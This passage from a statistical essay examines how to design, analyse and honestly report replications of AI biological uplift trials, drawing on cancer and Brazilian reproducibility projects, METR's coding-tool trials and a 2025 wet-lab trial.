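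| Original estimate inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 17 of 97 (18%) |

The 79% is less impressive because chance alone would give 50%. The 43% significance rate is well below the 87% the team would have expected if the replications were consistent with the originals.

A prediction interval is the range in which a new study's estimate should fall, allowing for chance error in both studies. An imprecise original study has a wide interval, so almost any replication will agree with it. The 2025 uplift trial, which found no uplift, has this problem. The hypothetical rerun's significant result of 13 successes against 5 would still fall inside the 2025 trial's interval and count as a successful replication.

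The cancer team planned each replication to have at least 80% power to detect the original effect. Such a replication would have had only about 7% power if the true effect was 15% of the original estimate. A non-significant replication is therefore good evidence that the original estimate was too large, but weak evidence that there is no effect. Errington and colleagues found that the P values of the non-significant replications were distributed roughly as they would be if none of the effects were real, but very small real effects would produce nearly the same distribution.

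After dozens of replications, the team claimed "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings". It had tried to replicate most of them only once. Spending the same money on many replications of a few findings would have shown more about those findings but less about the field.

### Brazil: several laboratories for each experiment

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative assigned each experiment to three laboratories. According to eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*, the initiative had a grant of about $275,000 to repeat 60 to 100 experiments and expected results in 2021. It published the results in 2025 as *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, after the pandemic and problems with suppliers had repeatedly delayed the laboratory work.

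The coordinating team chose 20 published experiments for each of three common methods, which were a cell assay, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. To limit costs, it excluded experiments that would cost more than about $1,300 per replication. Three laboratories were meant to replicate each of the 60 experiments, for a total of 180 replications, but the laboratories produced about 145. Each replication was supposed to have 95% power to detect the original effect.

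The team used five criteria for success:

- The original estimate lies inside the prediction interval from the combined replications.
- The combined replication estimate lies inside the original's confidence interval.
- The combined replication estimate is significant and in the same direction as the original.
- At least half of the individual replications are significant in that direction.
- At least half of the laboratories judge that the result replicated.

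Bradford, in *Brazilian Scientists Evaluate Reproducibility in Biomedical Research*, reports that the team could replicate less than half of the findings.

Some of those failures could reflect imprecise replications, so the team planned a separate analysis of the experiments whose combined replications had at least 80% power to detect the original difference. It calculated this power from the original effect and the variability the laboratories observed. This avoids the circularity of "observed power" for the same reason that Hong and colleagues' calculation does.

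The Brazilian team also checked whether its replications were sound. Three members of a committee reviewed each one without seeing its results, and the main analysis included only those the committee accepted. Hiding the results matters because people judge methods differently once they know the outcome. In the cancer project, reviewers raised no concerns when the replication team proposed testing a drug on different cell lines from those in the original study. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers blamed the cell lines and asked the team to label the result "inconclusive". The team discussed the cell lines as a possible explanation but refused the label, because nobody had tested whether the different lines mattered.

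The Brazilian team checked its work carefully, but after posting the first version of its results, it found mistakes in how it had compiled the laboratories' data. It corrected 26 replications, 18% of the total, and changed its decision about whether to count seven.

### Why two null results don't add up to evidence of no effect

The cancer project also repeated 15 effects that the original researchers had interpreted as null and reported with numerical results. It counted a replication as successful if its result was also not significant, and 11 of the 15 met that standard.

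Pawel and colleagues object that counting two non-significant results as a successful replication does not limit how often researchers will wrongly conclude that an effect is absent. By contrast, researchers who claim an effect only when two trials are both significant at the 5% level will be wrong 0.25% of the time if there is no effect (5% of 5%). Suppose AI doubles novices' success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Two trials with ten people per arm, analyzed with Fisher's exact test, would both be non-significant about 97% of the time, so researchers who counted this as a successful replication would almost always conclude that AI does not help.

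Pawel and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the 15 pairs with equivalence tests. They set a generous margin, a standardized difference of 0.74, when researchers in the social and medical sciences usually call 0.8 a large effect. A pair succeeded only if both the original and the replication passed. Four pairs did, and the other 11 were inconclusive. To get back to 11 successes, they would have needed a margin above 2.

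They also calculated Bayes factors, here the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one. A value of 5 means the data are five times as probable under no effect, and a value near 1 means they hardly distinguish the two possibilities. Both studies had a Bayes factor above 3, a common threshold for "substantial" evidence of no effect, in only 1 of the 15 pairs.

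Two of the pairs that the cancer project counted as successes show why the methods matter. In a study of the tissue around tumors, the estimated effects were small. The Bayes factors of 5 in the original and 4.1 in the replication were fair evidence for no effect, although the original narrowly failed the equivalence test. In a leukemia study, the estimated effects were large in both experiments, but the samples were so small that neither result was significant. The Bayes factors were close to 1 and slightly favored an effect.

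Two null results can together provide evidence that an effect exists, because combining them increases statistical power. When Errington and colleagues combined each original result with its replication, 5 of the 15 null effects became significant, though two of the originals were already significant.

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors can also disagree. In one experiment with 514 observations in the original and 1,153 in the replication, the Bayes factors gave evidence against an effect of exactly zero, while the equivalence tests showed that the effect was too small to matter. Uplift matters when it is large enough to be dangerous, so a Bayes factor is most useful when it compares no effect with an uplift that would change a decision.

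For the 2025 trial, a simple version of that calculation compares how probable the results are if AI made no difference with how probable they are if it doubled the success rate, using the control rate that fits best in each case. The results are about 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference, so someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would raise the probability of no effect to about 72%. The results are about 7 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it tripled the success rate. The trial is fairly good evidence against a tripling and weak evidence against a doubling.

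### METR's coding trial and its rerun

METR's trial of AI coding tools is closer to an uplift trial, because it compared people's performance with and without AI. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between February and June 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports their results separately from those of the new recruits.

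| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither estimate from the second trial differs significantly from zero, but both differ from the 2025 estimate by more than chance would usually produce. Treating the groups as independent gives P values of roughly 0.02 for the returning developers and 0.03 for the new ones. These values are approximate, partly because ten people were in both trials.

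METR does not trust the new estimates, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI would probably have helped most.

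Other problems arose after METR assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran AI agents in the background often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble reporting how long each task took.

METR published the estimates with their intervals, but called the data "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect and "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown. It thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup, and that developers are likely to be faster with AI in early 2026 than they were a year earlier. That conclusion relies partly on conversations with participants, and METR warns that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable.

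A confidence interval accounts only for random error. Ten times as many developers would have narrowed the intervals but left them centered on the same biased estimates. A replication can be inconclusive because it is too small or because its sample is skewed, and enrolling more people fixes only the first problem.

### What carries over to wet-lab uplift trials

Participants in a wet-lab trial all work on the same tasks, so they cannot hold any back, and the trial randomizes people rather than tasks. METR lists both features among possible changes to its own design, but warns that randomizing people would worsen recruitment bias and reduce power. Wet-lab trials may face the same recruitment problem as people come to depend on AI, because those who dislike working without it may refuse to sign up for eight weeks in which they might have to. The two arms would still be comparable, but the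 result would apply only to people willing to work without AI.

People who drop out after learning their arm are a greater threat than people who decline to take part, because dropouts can make the arms differ. The 2025 trial shows no sign of this, since 12 of 76 people in the Internet arm and 13 of 77 in the LLM arm failed to attend regularly, but a rerun could turn out differently. Its planners can measure both problems cheaply by recording how many eligible people decline, and why, and by counting dropouts in each arm.

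The 85% drop in effect sizes in the cancer replications does not apply directly to AI uplift trials. The cancer experiments were mostly positive results from prominent papers, with a median sample of eight, and some of the original researchers may have published only what worked. The 2025 uplift trial was preregistered, reported its planned outcomes and found no significant uplift, so it has no inflated effect to shrink. But if a future trial reports a large uplift from a small sample, a replication planned around that estimate would probably be too small.

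An outside team that tried to repeat the 2025 trial could run into the same gaps in documentation as the cancer project. It would need the scoring standards, starting materials and staff instructions as well as the published paper. Active Site had already lowered its threshold for virus production because the amounts of starting material were small, so another laboratory that supplied different amounts could get a different success rate even with the same models. Active Site could avoid most of these problems by repeating its own trial, but it might then repeat any flaw in the design.

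If an uplift replication took 197 weeks from planning to publication, as in the cancer project, it would describe AI models several years out of date. Much of the cancer project's time went to tracking down missing details and to peer review, so a team that wrote full protocols during the original trial could save a good part of it.

The Brazilian design is harder to copy. The 2025 trial took place in one laboratory in one city, so nobody knows how much its results depended on the staff or the local participants. A replication with 25 people per arm at each of three sites would match the size of the original. But at a 6.6% success rate, the expected number of successes on the core sequence would be fewer than two per arm at each site, far too few to show whether the sites differ. The comparison would be more informative for cell culture because success was far more common.

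The Brazilian committee's method would transfer easily to uplift trials, which will always have some irregularities, such as participants who secretly use a chatbot or a batch of cells that dies. Reviewers who don't know the results can decide whether those problems disqualify a trial, and having them do so before anyone calculates the uplift would cost little.

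## Getting more information from few participants

Detecting a doubling of novices' success rate takes about 250 people per arm, which few funders will pay for. Planners can get more information from a smaller trial by recording more about each participant, assigning fewer people to control groups, or combining several trials. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for having fewer participants, and if the assumption is wrong, the result can be precise but misleading.

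### Choosing and grading the outcome

The simplest improvement is to use a task that roughly half of the Internet arm can finish. The next table shows how many people each arm needs to detect a doubling of the odds of success, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. It uses odds rather than success rates because a rate above 50% cannot double. The last row uses a standard sample-size formula for graded outcomes.

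| Outcome | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 6.6% of the Internet arm succeeds | about 315 |
| Pass or fail, 40% of the Internet arm succeeds | about 102 |
| Progress scale with five equally common levels | about 80 |

Most of the reduction in sample size comes from measuring a more common outcome instead of a rare one. Replacing a well-chosen pass-or-fail task with a five-level scale reduces the sample size by only about another fifth.

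An easier task is useful only if uplift on it resembles uplift on the hard task that people worry about. Active Site deliberately made conditions very challenging for novices. In the 2025 trial, the LLM arm did better at cell culture and slightly worse at cloning, so an easier trial of cell culture alone would not have shown that the models were poor at cloning.

Planners can keep a hard task and still gain precision by scoring partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided cloning into eight levels, from never attempting it to producing two perfect plasmids, and recorded the highest level each person reached. They then estimated one odds ratio for the whole scale. The extra precision comes from this single estimate, which assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every level by the same factor. Under that assumption, the many people who differ on early levels help estimate the effect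 on the last one, which few people reach.

The main objection to graded analysis is that partial progress may not predict completion. In cloning, 22 of 77 people in the LLM arm reached the milestone of one nearly correct plasmid, compared with 18 of 76 in the Internet arm. But only 12 of those 22 finished the task, compared with 14 of the 18. The gap could easily be chance (one-sided P of about 0.11), and the comparison is not randomized because it includes only people who reached the milestone. Still, the graded model gave a probability of at least 81% that AI helped people get further in cloning, even though slightly fewer people in the LLM arm finished. If AI mainly helps novices to start, a graded analysis will show uplift even when no more of them finish.

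A scale can also have its levels in the wrong order. In the LLM arm, 14 people succeeded at virus production but only ten reached the milestone that was supposed to come first, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. The milestone required more than 25% of cells to glow green, a sign that they had taken up the DNA, while success depended on how much virus the cells made. The team lowered the success threshold after the last session but seems to have left the milestone unchanged. For the later step-by-step analysis, it used a 5% cutoff instead.

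Replication planners can reduce these problems by first testing the scale on a pilot group and checking that people who reach each level are more likely to finish than those who don't. They should also report completion next to the graded result. If the two disagree, completion is better evidence of whether novices could produce a virus, though the graded result is more useful for seeing where they got stuck.

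### Time to success

A pass-or-fail outcome doesn't distinguish someone who succeeds in week two from someone who succeeds in week eight, but recording the date of success does. In cell culture, half of the LLM arm had succeeded by about day 31 and half of the Internet arm by about day 45. Comparing the arms' timing gave a one-sided P value of 0.012, while comparing pass rates gave 0.059. The two methods differed more for micropipetting, where most people in both arms eventually passed. Comparing pass rates gave P = 0.329 and comparing timing gave P = 0.016.

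Measuring how long participants take to finish a task helps most when the task is too easy for completion rates to distinguish the arms. It does little for a rare outcome, because the power of a timing comparison depends on the number of successes. Detecting a doubling in the daily chance of success takes about 51 successes across both arms, and the core sequence had nine. The arms' average times there differed by 0.1 days, with an interval from −1.3 to +1.5 days.

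The extra precision depends on how the analysis treats people who quit. The main analysis counted them as failures. The timing analysis removed them on the day they left, which assumes they would have succeeded at the same rate as those who stayed. That is optimistic, because people who quit were probably struggling. The assumption did not favor either arm much in 2025, when attendance problems were about equally common in both, but it would if one arm lost more people than the other.

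Participants also chose how to divide their hours among tasks, so someone might finish cell culture early only by neglecting cloning. Hong and colleagues therefore treat time to completion as a sign of overall efficiency. Faster success matters for risk only if a lack of time would otherwise stop a malicious novice.

### Several tasks per person

Each participant can attempt several tasks, but five results from one person contain less information than five results from five people. If m is the number of tasks and r is the correlation between one person's results, a group of n people provides about as much information as

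n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

people who each did one task. With 76 people, five tasks and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 173. No number of extra tasks can take it above n / r, or about 253. The formula also assumes that AI helps equally on every task. Extra tasks aren't free either, because they compete for the same laboratory hours.

A hierarchical model, like the one Hong and colleagues fitted to the 2025 data after the trial, estimates how closely the effects on different tasks are related instead of assuming they are equal. Hong and colleagues scored four models on how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. Adding a term for each person's skill improved the score by about 54 points, from −363 to −309, while letting the tasks share information improved it by only about two, from −311 to −309. The trial gave strong evidence that some people were better at laboratory work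 than others, but almost none that uplift on one task predicts uplift on another. Sharing information across tasks is therefore mostly an assumption, and a replication's planners should fix it in advance and show how the result changes without it.

### One control arm for several models

Testing two AI models in separate trials with 250 people per arm takes 1,000 people, while testing both in one trial with a shared control group takes 750. With three models, the numbers are 1,500 and 1,000. This saving is the strongest argument for adding models to a trial, although each new arm still adds most of the cost of its own participants.

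Because every model is compared with the same control arm, a control arm that happens to contain unusually few capable people will make every model look more helpful than it is. If three models give no uplift and each is tested at a one-sided 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 12%. A stricter threshold for each model corrects this false positive risk but requires more participants. Making the control arm larger than the others also helps slightly. With 1,000 people and three models, the best split puts about 366 in the control arm and 211 in each of the others, which reduces the variance of each comparison by about 7% compared with an equal split.

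The method assumes little else, as long as all the arms run at the same time. That condition is hard to meet when models come out every few weeks. In the continuous trial that Righetti suggested in his post for METR, people who used a new model in December could be compared with controls from March. That comparison is reliable only if the controls enrolled in the same period or nothing relevant changed in between.

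### Borrowing an earlier trial's controls

A new trial could go further and use the 76 people from Active Site's 2025 Internet arm as controls, but this would save less than it seems to. The next table assumes 152 new participants, a true control rate of 6.6%, and a doubling of that rate with AI. Its figures use the normal approximation, which is somewhat optimistic.

| Use of the 152 new participants | Controls | Power |
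|---|---|---|
| 76 with AI, 76 without | 76 new | 39% |
| 76 with AI, 76 without | 76 new and 76 borrowed | 45% |
| All 152 with AI | 76 borrowed | 51% |

Borrowing adds little because most of the uncertainty comes from the LLM arm, where successes are more common and counts vary more. Only the last design gains much, but it isn't randomized, so the difference between its arms also includes the effects of anything else that changed between 2025 and the year of the new trial.

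If the new participants would have succeeded 13.2% of the time without AI, and AI gave them no help, comparing them with the 2025 controls would still make AI appear to double the success rate. This false result would be statistically significant about half the time, and more often with a larger LLM arm.

Several things could shift the control rate that much:

- **Recruitment.** In 2025, each standard deviation on a test of nonverbal reasoning almost doubled a person's odds of succeeding at cell culture. Participants averaged about 115 on a test where the general population averages 100. If a new group scored one standard deviation lower, the Internet arm's success rate in cell culture would be expected to fall from 55% to about 39%. Prior biology experience, which is what recruiters usually screen for, had no clear relationship with success, so matching on it would not solve the problem.
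- **Search engines.** A later Internet arm would search a web with more AI-written pages, and its firewall might miss newer AI tools. Either could raise the control rate without anyone in the trial breaking a rule.
- **Tasks.** A team that kept the original threshold for virus production, supplied more starting material, or gave participants a shorter list of reagents would change the success rate in both arms. The borrowed controls did the old version.

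Statisticians often reduce the bias from borrowed participants by giving them less weight, and less still if the old and new control groups differ. This safeguard barely works with five successes among 76 people, because detecting a rise in the control rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take at least 250 people in each control group. The new trial would need as many to detect a doubling caused by AI. The 2025 control rate is much safer to use for planning, because a mistake there can make the trial too small but does not bias its result.

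### Stopping early

A trial can also use fewer participants if the analysts look at the results partway through and stop when the difference is already large or a significant result has become very unlikely. Each look adds another chance of a false positive. With one look halfway and another at the end, both at the one-sided 5% level, the overall false-positive rate is about 8%. A common correction requires much stronger evidence at the first look, such as a P value below about 0.009, and keeps the final threshold close to 0.05.

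Stopping early reduces recruitment only if participants enroll in batches. In the 2025 trial, everyone began together, so stopping would have saved some laboratory time but no recruitment. A trial of 500 people spread over four rounds could stop between rounds. If AI truly doubled the success rate from 6.6%, an analysis halfway through with that strict threshold would end the trial about 27% of the time, reducing the average number of participants by about 67.

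Stopping early because AI appears to help saves participants but exaggerates the uplift. If the true rise is 6.6 points, a trial could stop at 125 people per arm only if it observed a rise of about 9 points or more, so every trial that stopped then would overstate the uplift by at least a third. Stopping because AI looks useless is also a poor choice when the aim is to show that the uplift is small, because the smaller sample leaves a wide confidence interval that may not exclude an uplift large enough to matter.

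### Pooling trials

Pooling three trials the size of Active Site's would give about 228 people per arm and, by the formula, about 77% power to detect a doubling from 6.6%. Reaching 80% power would take 250 people per arm, or roughly 280 with Fisher's exact test. Three inconclusive trials can therefore be fairly informative when pooled, provided that their teams agree on the tasks, success standards and analysis before any of them starts.

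The 77% assumes that all three trials measure the same effect. Suppose instead that the true rise averages 6.6 points but varies between trials with a standard deviation of 5 points, because staff, participants and AI models differ. Power to show that the average rise is above zero then drops to about 50%. Even with unlimited participants in each trial, power would reach only about 74%, because the trials would still sample only three of the possible effects. In practice it would be lower, because three trials are too few to estimate how much the effects vary.

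Differences between AI models are a bigger problem for pooling trials than differences between laboratories, because a change of model changes what the average means. Pooling trials from 2025, 2026 and 2027 would give the average uplift from three generations of models, two of which hardly anyone would still be using. A company deciding how to protect its newest model needs the latest estimate, even though it is less precise than the pooled one.

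Pooling can also hide a real change. In the hypothetical rerun described earlier, 13 of 77 people with newer models succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 without, a significant difference (P = 0.041). Adding the 2025 results gives 17 of 154 against 10 of 152, and P rises to about 0.12. If the newer models really were better, the pooled estimate would understate their effect. Analysts could instead estimate a trend over time, but that takes many more than two or three trials.

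The trials also have to measure the same kind of work. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and wet-lab studies. They recommend separate measurements of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure.

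### Text-based trials

Trials in which people answer questions or write plans cost much less than wet-lab trials. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices. Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over about two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding task each. At the paper's pay rates and time limits, participants would have earned at most about $44,000 to $88,000 in total, depending on how one reads its counts of participants per task, compared with up to about $560,000 in the 2025 wet-lab trial.

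The ten participants gave at least 390 answers to the written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own control and differences in ability largely cancelled out. This design assumes that nothing carries over from one condition to the other. Someone who learns a concept from a chatbot on Monday may still use it on Tuesday when working without AI, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

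The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure appears to be an odds ratio, because the interval given with it (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. That is still a very large effect, and it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Asking each participant more questions gives a more precise estimate of how much those participants gain from AI, but estimating the gain for other people also requires more participants. One person's answers are correlated because they all depend on that person's intelligence, patience and habits with a chatbot. If the correlation is 0.1, the formula above makes 40 answers worth about eight independent ones. Alternating conditions removes some of this problem, but people also differ in how much AI helps them. If that benefit varied between people with a standard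 deviation of 10 percentage points, the average for ten people would have a standard error of at least about 3 points, however many questions they answered.

Other text-based trials have had mixed results. According to Chan and colleagues, an OpenAI study of 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant uplift from GPT-4, and a RAND study found no significant difference in how workable people's attack plans were. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's newer trials, described in the system cards (safety reports) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those results contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had as few as eight to ten participants, so the Anthropic results probably deserve the same caution as a small wet-lab pilot.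 Chatbots improved a great deal between the earlier and later studies, which may explain much of the difference.

None of these trials can establish what happens in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues say that whether their results carry over to physical work is an urgent, open question. On a coding task about designing DNA fragments, their participants scored 0.778 on average with AI and 0.167 without. In the wet-lab trial, which used AI models of about the same age, the LLM arm did no better than the Internet arm at cloning, a task that begins with choosing DNA fragments. The tasks and participants were different, but a prediction of the wet-lab result based on the coding result would have been badly wrong.

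The results of text-based trials also depend on what the control group receives. In one long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper, and the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534). They think much of AI's potential benefit would have been finding that paper. The participants' instructions also left out a required section, so the result should be treated with caution. Still, it suggests that part of the uplift in text-based trials comes from faster searching, which may matter less over eight weeks in a laboratory.

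A developer could still use a cheap text-based trial to decide whether an expensive wet-lab trial is necessary, because novices who cannot plan an experiment on paper with AI are unlikely to carry it out. Few of today's models are so weak that novices using them would be likely to fail at this planning.

### Rereading the 2025 transcripts

The 2025 trial's records can still yield new information without new participants. Rodriguez and colleagues, at RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, examined the LLM arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. They concentrated on one part of the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a library of 17 DNA fragments and a suitable method of joining them. This part requires no manual skill, so AI should have been good at it, and the notebooks show what each person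 did.

In the original scoring, 60 people in the LLM arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect fragments, so Rodriguez and colleagues rescored everyone by what they used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the LLM arm |
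|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the correct fragments | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people whose plan could have worked, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the original scoring. The interval is wide, from about 26% to 59%, because the group is so small. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% a possible upper figure because the people who chose the wrong fragments might also have failed at the bench. That seems likely, since those who worked out the correct plan were probably more capable in general.

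The recount also weakens the graded analysis, because requesting the correct materials was one of the 22 steps on which Hong and colleagues compared the arms. At least 23 people passed that step and then used the wrong fragments. Using the step to measure uplift would require rescoring the Internet arm's notebooks in the same way.

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the advice of mid-2025 and 2026 models. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, including recommending the wrong fragments and method, and handle badly written prompts much better. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

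This comparison costs little and can be repeated for every new model. Because each model can answer the same questions, differences in the participants' ability cannot affect it. It gives good evidence about whether the advice is correct, but much weaker evidence about what novices would do with better advice. A conversation changes after the first different answer, so the rest of an old transcript no longer shows what the person would have asked. People also ignore or misunderstand correct advice, and 23 people used the wrong fragments even though they had requested the right ones. The transcripts also cannot provide a new control rate. The researchers chose this part of the task partly because they expected AI to do well on it, so the improvement may be smaller on other parts.

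Planners can use the recount to estimate the possible effect of better advice. If all 60 people in the LLM arm who requested materials had used the correct fragments and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the arm's 77 people would have finished cloning (32%), compared with 18% of the Internet arm. Detecting that difference would take about 115 people per arm. In 2025, four people in the LLM arm finished the whole core sequence, a third of the number who finished cloning. If that share held, about eight would have finished the core sequence (11%, against 6.6% of the Internet arm), and detecting that difference would take about 550 people per arm. Under these generous assumptions, a rerun with 76 people per arm would have about 64% power by the formula to detect the improvement in cloning, but only about 23% power to detect the improvement in the core sequence.

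## How to report an inconclusive confidential replication

AI companies and government institutes run some uplift trials without publishing the tasks or the data. Outsiders see only a sentence or two, often saying that the trial found "no significant uplift", and many find this reassuring. But a small trial will usually find no significant uplift whether or not AI helps, and null replications in other fields are often uninformative for the same reason. Readers of a confidential trial can't see the numbers they would need to notice this.

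### An invented trial of 120 people

Suppose a company privately repeats an earlier trial that found no significant uplift. The company assigns 60 novices to each arm. If 20% of the Internet arm and 40% of the LLM arm succeed, as it expects, a one-sided 5% test has about 79% power. It decides beforehand that a rise of less than 10 percentage points in the success rate would be negligible. The task is harder than expected, and 4 people succeed in the Internet arm and 8 in the LLM arm.

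Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided P value of 0.18. The risk difference is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.6 to +18.2. The risk ratio is 2, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 6. The company could summarize this in either of the following ways.

| Misleading summary | Accurate summary |
|---|---|
| In a randomized laboratory trial, novices with access to the model were not significantly more likely to complete the task than novices with internet access alone (P = 0.18). The trial found no evidence of meaningful uplift. | Eight of 60 novices with the model completed the task (13.3%), compared with 4 of 60 with the internet alone (6.7%). The difference was 6.7 points (95% interval −4.6 to +18.2, one-sided P = 0.18). The planners had expected success rates of 20% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting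 a doubling. Under the rule set beforehand, the result is inconclusive. |

The numbers in the first summary are correct, but the company could have written the same first sentence if anywhere from 0 to 10 people in the LLM arm had succeeded. With 4 successes in the Internet arm, the LLM arm needed 11 for significance (P = 0.048).

The misleading summary also shifts readers' beliefs in the wrong direction. The results are about 2.1 times as probable if AI doubles the success rate as if it makes no difference, using the best-fitting control rate in each case. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give doubling a probability of about 68%, but a reader of the misleading summary would probably put it below 50%.

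### What the report should contain

Most of what readers need fits in a short table.

| Item | In the invented trial | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned to each arm, and successes | 60 and 60, with 4 and 8 successes | Anyone can recalculate the result and combine it with others |
| Control rate, expected and observed | 20% expected, 6.7% observed | A large gap means the trial had less power than planned to detect a given ratio |
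| Planned effect and power | 79% power to detect a rise from 20% to 40% | Readers can see which effects the trial was likely to miss |
| Equivalence margin | 10 points | Without a margin, nobody can say whether the trial excluded an uplift that matters |
| Estimate and interval | +6.7 points (−4.6 to +18.2), risk ratio 2 (0.6 to 6) | The interval contains both zero and a large uplift |
| Changes to the plan | None | A changed success threshold can add or remove successes |
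| AI models used | Names, versions, dates of access, and whether safeguards were on | Results go out of date, and safeguards can hide help that a determined user would get |
| Verdict | Inconclusive | Readers should not have to work it out from the P value |

Planners should also calculate the chance that the trial will exclude an uplift that matters. In the invented trial, if AI had no effect and 20% of each arm succeeded as planned, the chance of excluding a 10-point rise was only about 39%. The trial would probably have detected a very large uplift, but if there was no uplift, it would probably not have ruled out a 10-point rise. Publishing both figures before recruitment would have made this clear.

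The verdict needs a rule that covers every possible result. Because the earlier trial found no uplift, the company could use a 90% confidence interval, as equivalence tests do, and apply this rule:

- The replication supports the earlier result if the interval ends below +10 points.
- It contradicts the earlier result if the interval starts above zero and reaches +10 points or more.
- It is inconclusive if the interval includes both zero and +10 points.

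The invented trial's 90% interval runs from −2.6 to +16.2 points, so the replication is inconclusive, and it would be even with a margin of 15 points. An interval from +1 to +8 would count as support even though it excludes zero, because the planners had agreed that such a small rise would be negligible. Readers who disagree with that margin can apply their own to the published interval.

The company has to fix the rule before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose a 17-point margin afterward and announce that the trial had confirmed the earlier finding. A dated preregistration would prevent this, and an outside body could hold it if the company does not want to publish it yet.

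The report should describe changes to the plan just as carefully. Hong and colleagues reported when and why they lowered the threshold for virus production in the 2025 trial, so readers can judge the change. In a confidential trial, outsiders who see only "no significant uplift" would not know that the definition of success had changed.

### Four numbers are enough to pool

Even if the company publishes only the two arm sizes and the two success counts, other researchers can combine its trial with earlier ones. Adding the invented results to those of the 2025 trial gives 12 successes among 137 people with AI and 9 among 136 without.

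| Trial | LLM arm | Internet arm | Risk difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | −1.4 points | −9.9 to +6.9 |
| Invented replication | 8 of 60 | 4 of 60 | +6.7 points | −4.6 to +18.2 |
| Both together | 12 of 137 | 9 of 136 | +2.1 points | −4.5 to +8.8 |

The combined interval excludes a rise of 10 points, which the replication alone could not do. The pooled data are still consistent with a doubling, since the risk ratio is 1.3 with an interval from about 0.6 to 3. Pooling assumes that the two trials used similar tasks and similarly helpful models, so the company would also need to describe the task in general terms and name the models.

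If the company publishes only "no significant uplift", researchers cannot add the trial to the table. The pooled estimate would stay at −1.4 points, and anyone relying on it would underestimate the uplift that the two trials together suggest. Publishing a P value as well would not fix this, because many different pairs of counts give similar P values.

### What needs to stay confidential

Some details of an uplift trial could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives examples of hazardous disclosures, such as detailed information on acquiring a weapon, critical steps of an attack, and pathogens whose properties are not widely known. In a wet-lab trial, the equivalents are working protocols, the exact steps where novices failed and how some got past them, and prompts that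 drew useful advice from a model.

Success counts and confidence intervals rarely need to be kept confidential. Someone who learns that 8 of 60 novices succeeded knows that the task is hard, but not how to do it. The arm sizes, expected rates, margin and verdict don't reveal how to do it either.

How much a team can publish also depends on the task. Hong and colleagues published how many people reached each of 22 steps, and described errors that the models made in cloning. But their virus was harmless, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had assessed the risks before publication. A team that used more sensitive tasks could leave out the steps and still release the totals.

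When a developer must withhold important details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the developer's report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share evaluation details with such bodies, so this is feasible. For a wet-lab replication, a useful statement would confirm that the counts match the laboratory records, that the team set the rule for its verdict before it had the results, and that the developer disclosed every related trial. Readers would learn almost nothing from a statement that only said the institute had "reviewed" the study.

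Even a good statement is a poor substitute for the counts, because readers have to trust the reviewer and still cannot pool the result.

### Objections to releasing the counts

Rivals could learn a little from success counts about how well a model helps novices, so companies might object that the counts are commercially sensitive. But rivals can usually buy access to a released model and test it, and a count from 120 people is too imprecise for a useful comparison between companies. The objection is stronger for an unreleased model, so the company could delay publication until launch, as long as it gives the reason for the delay and its length.

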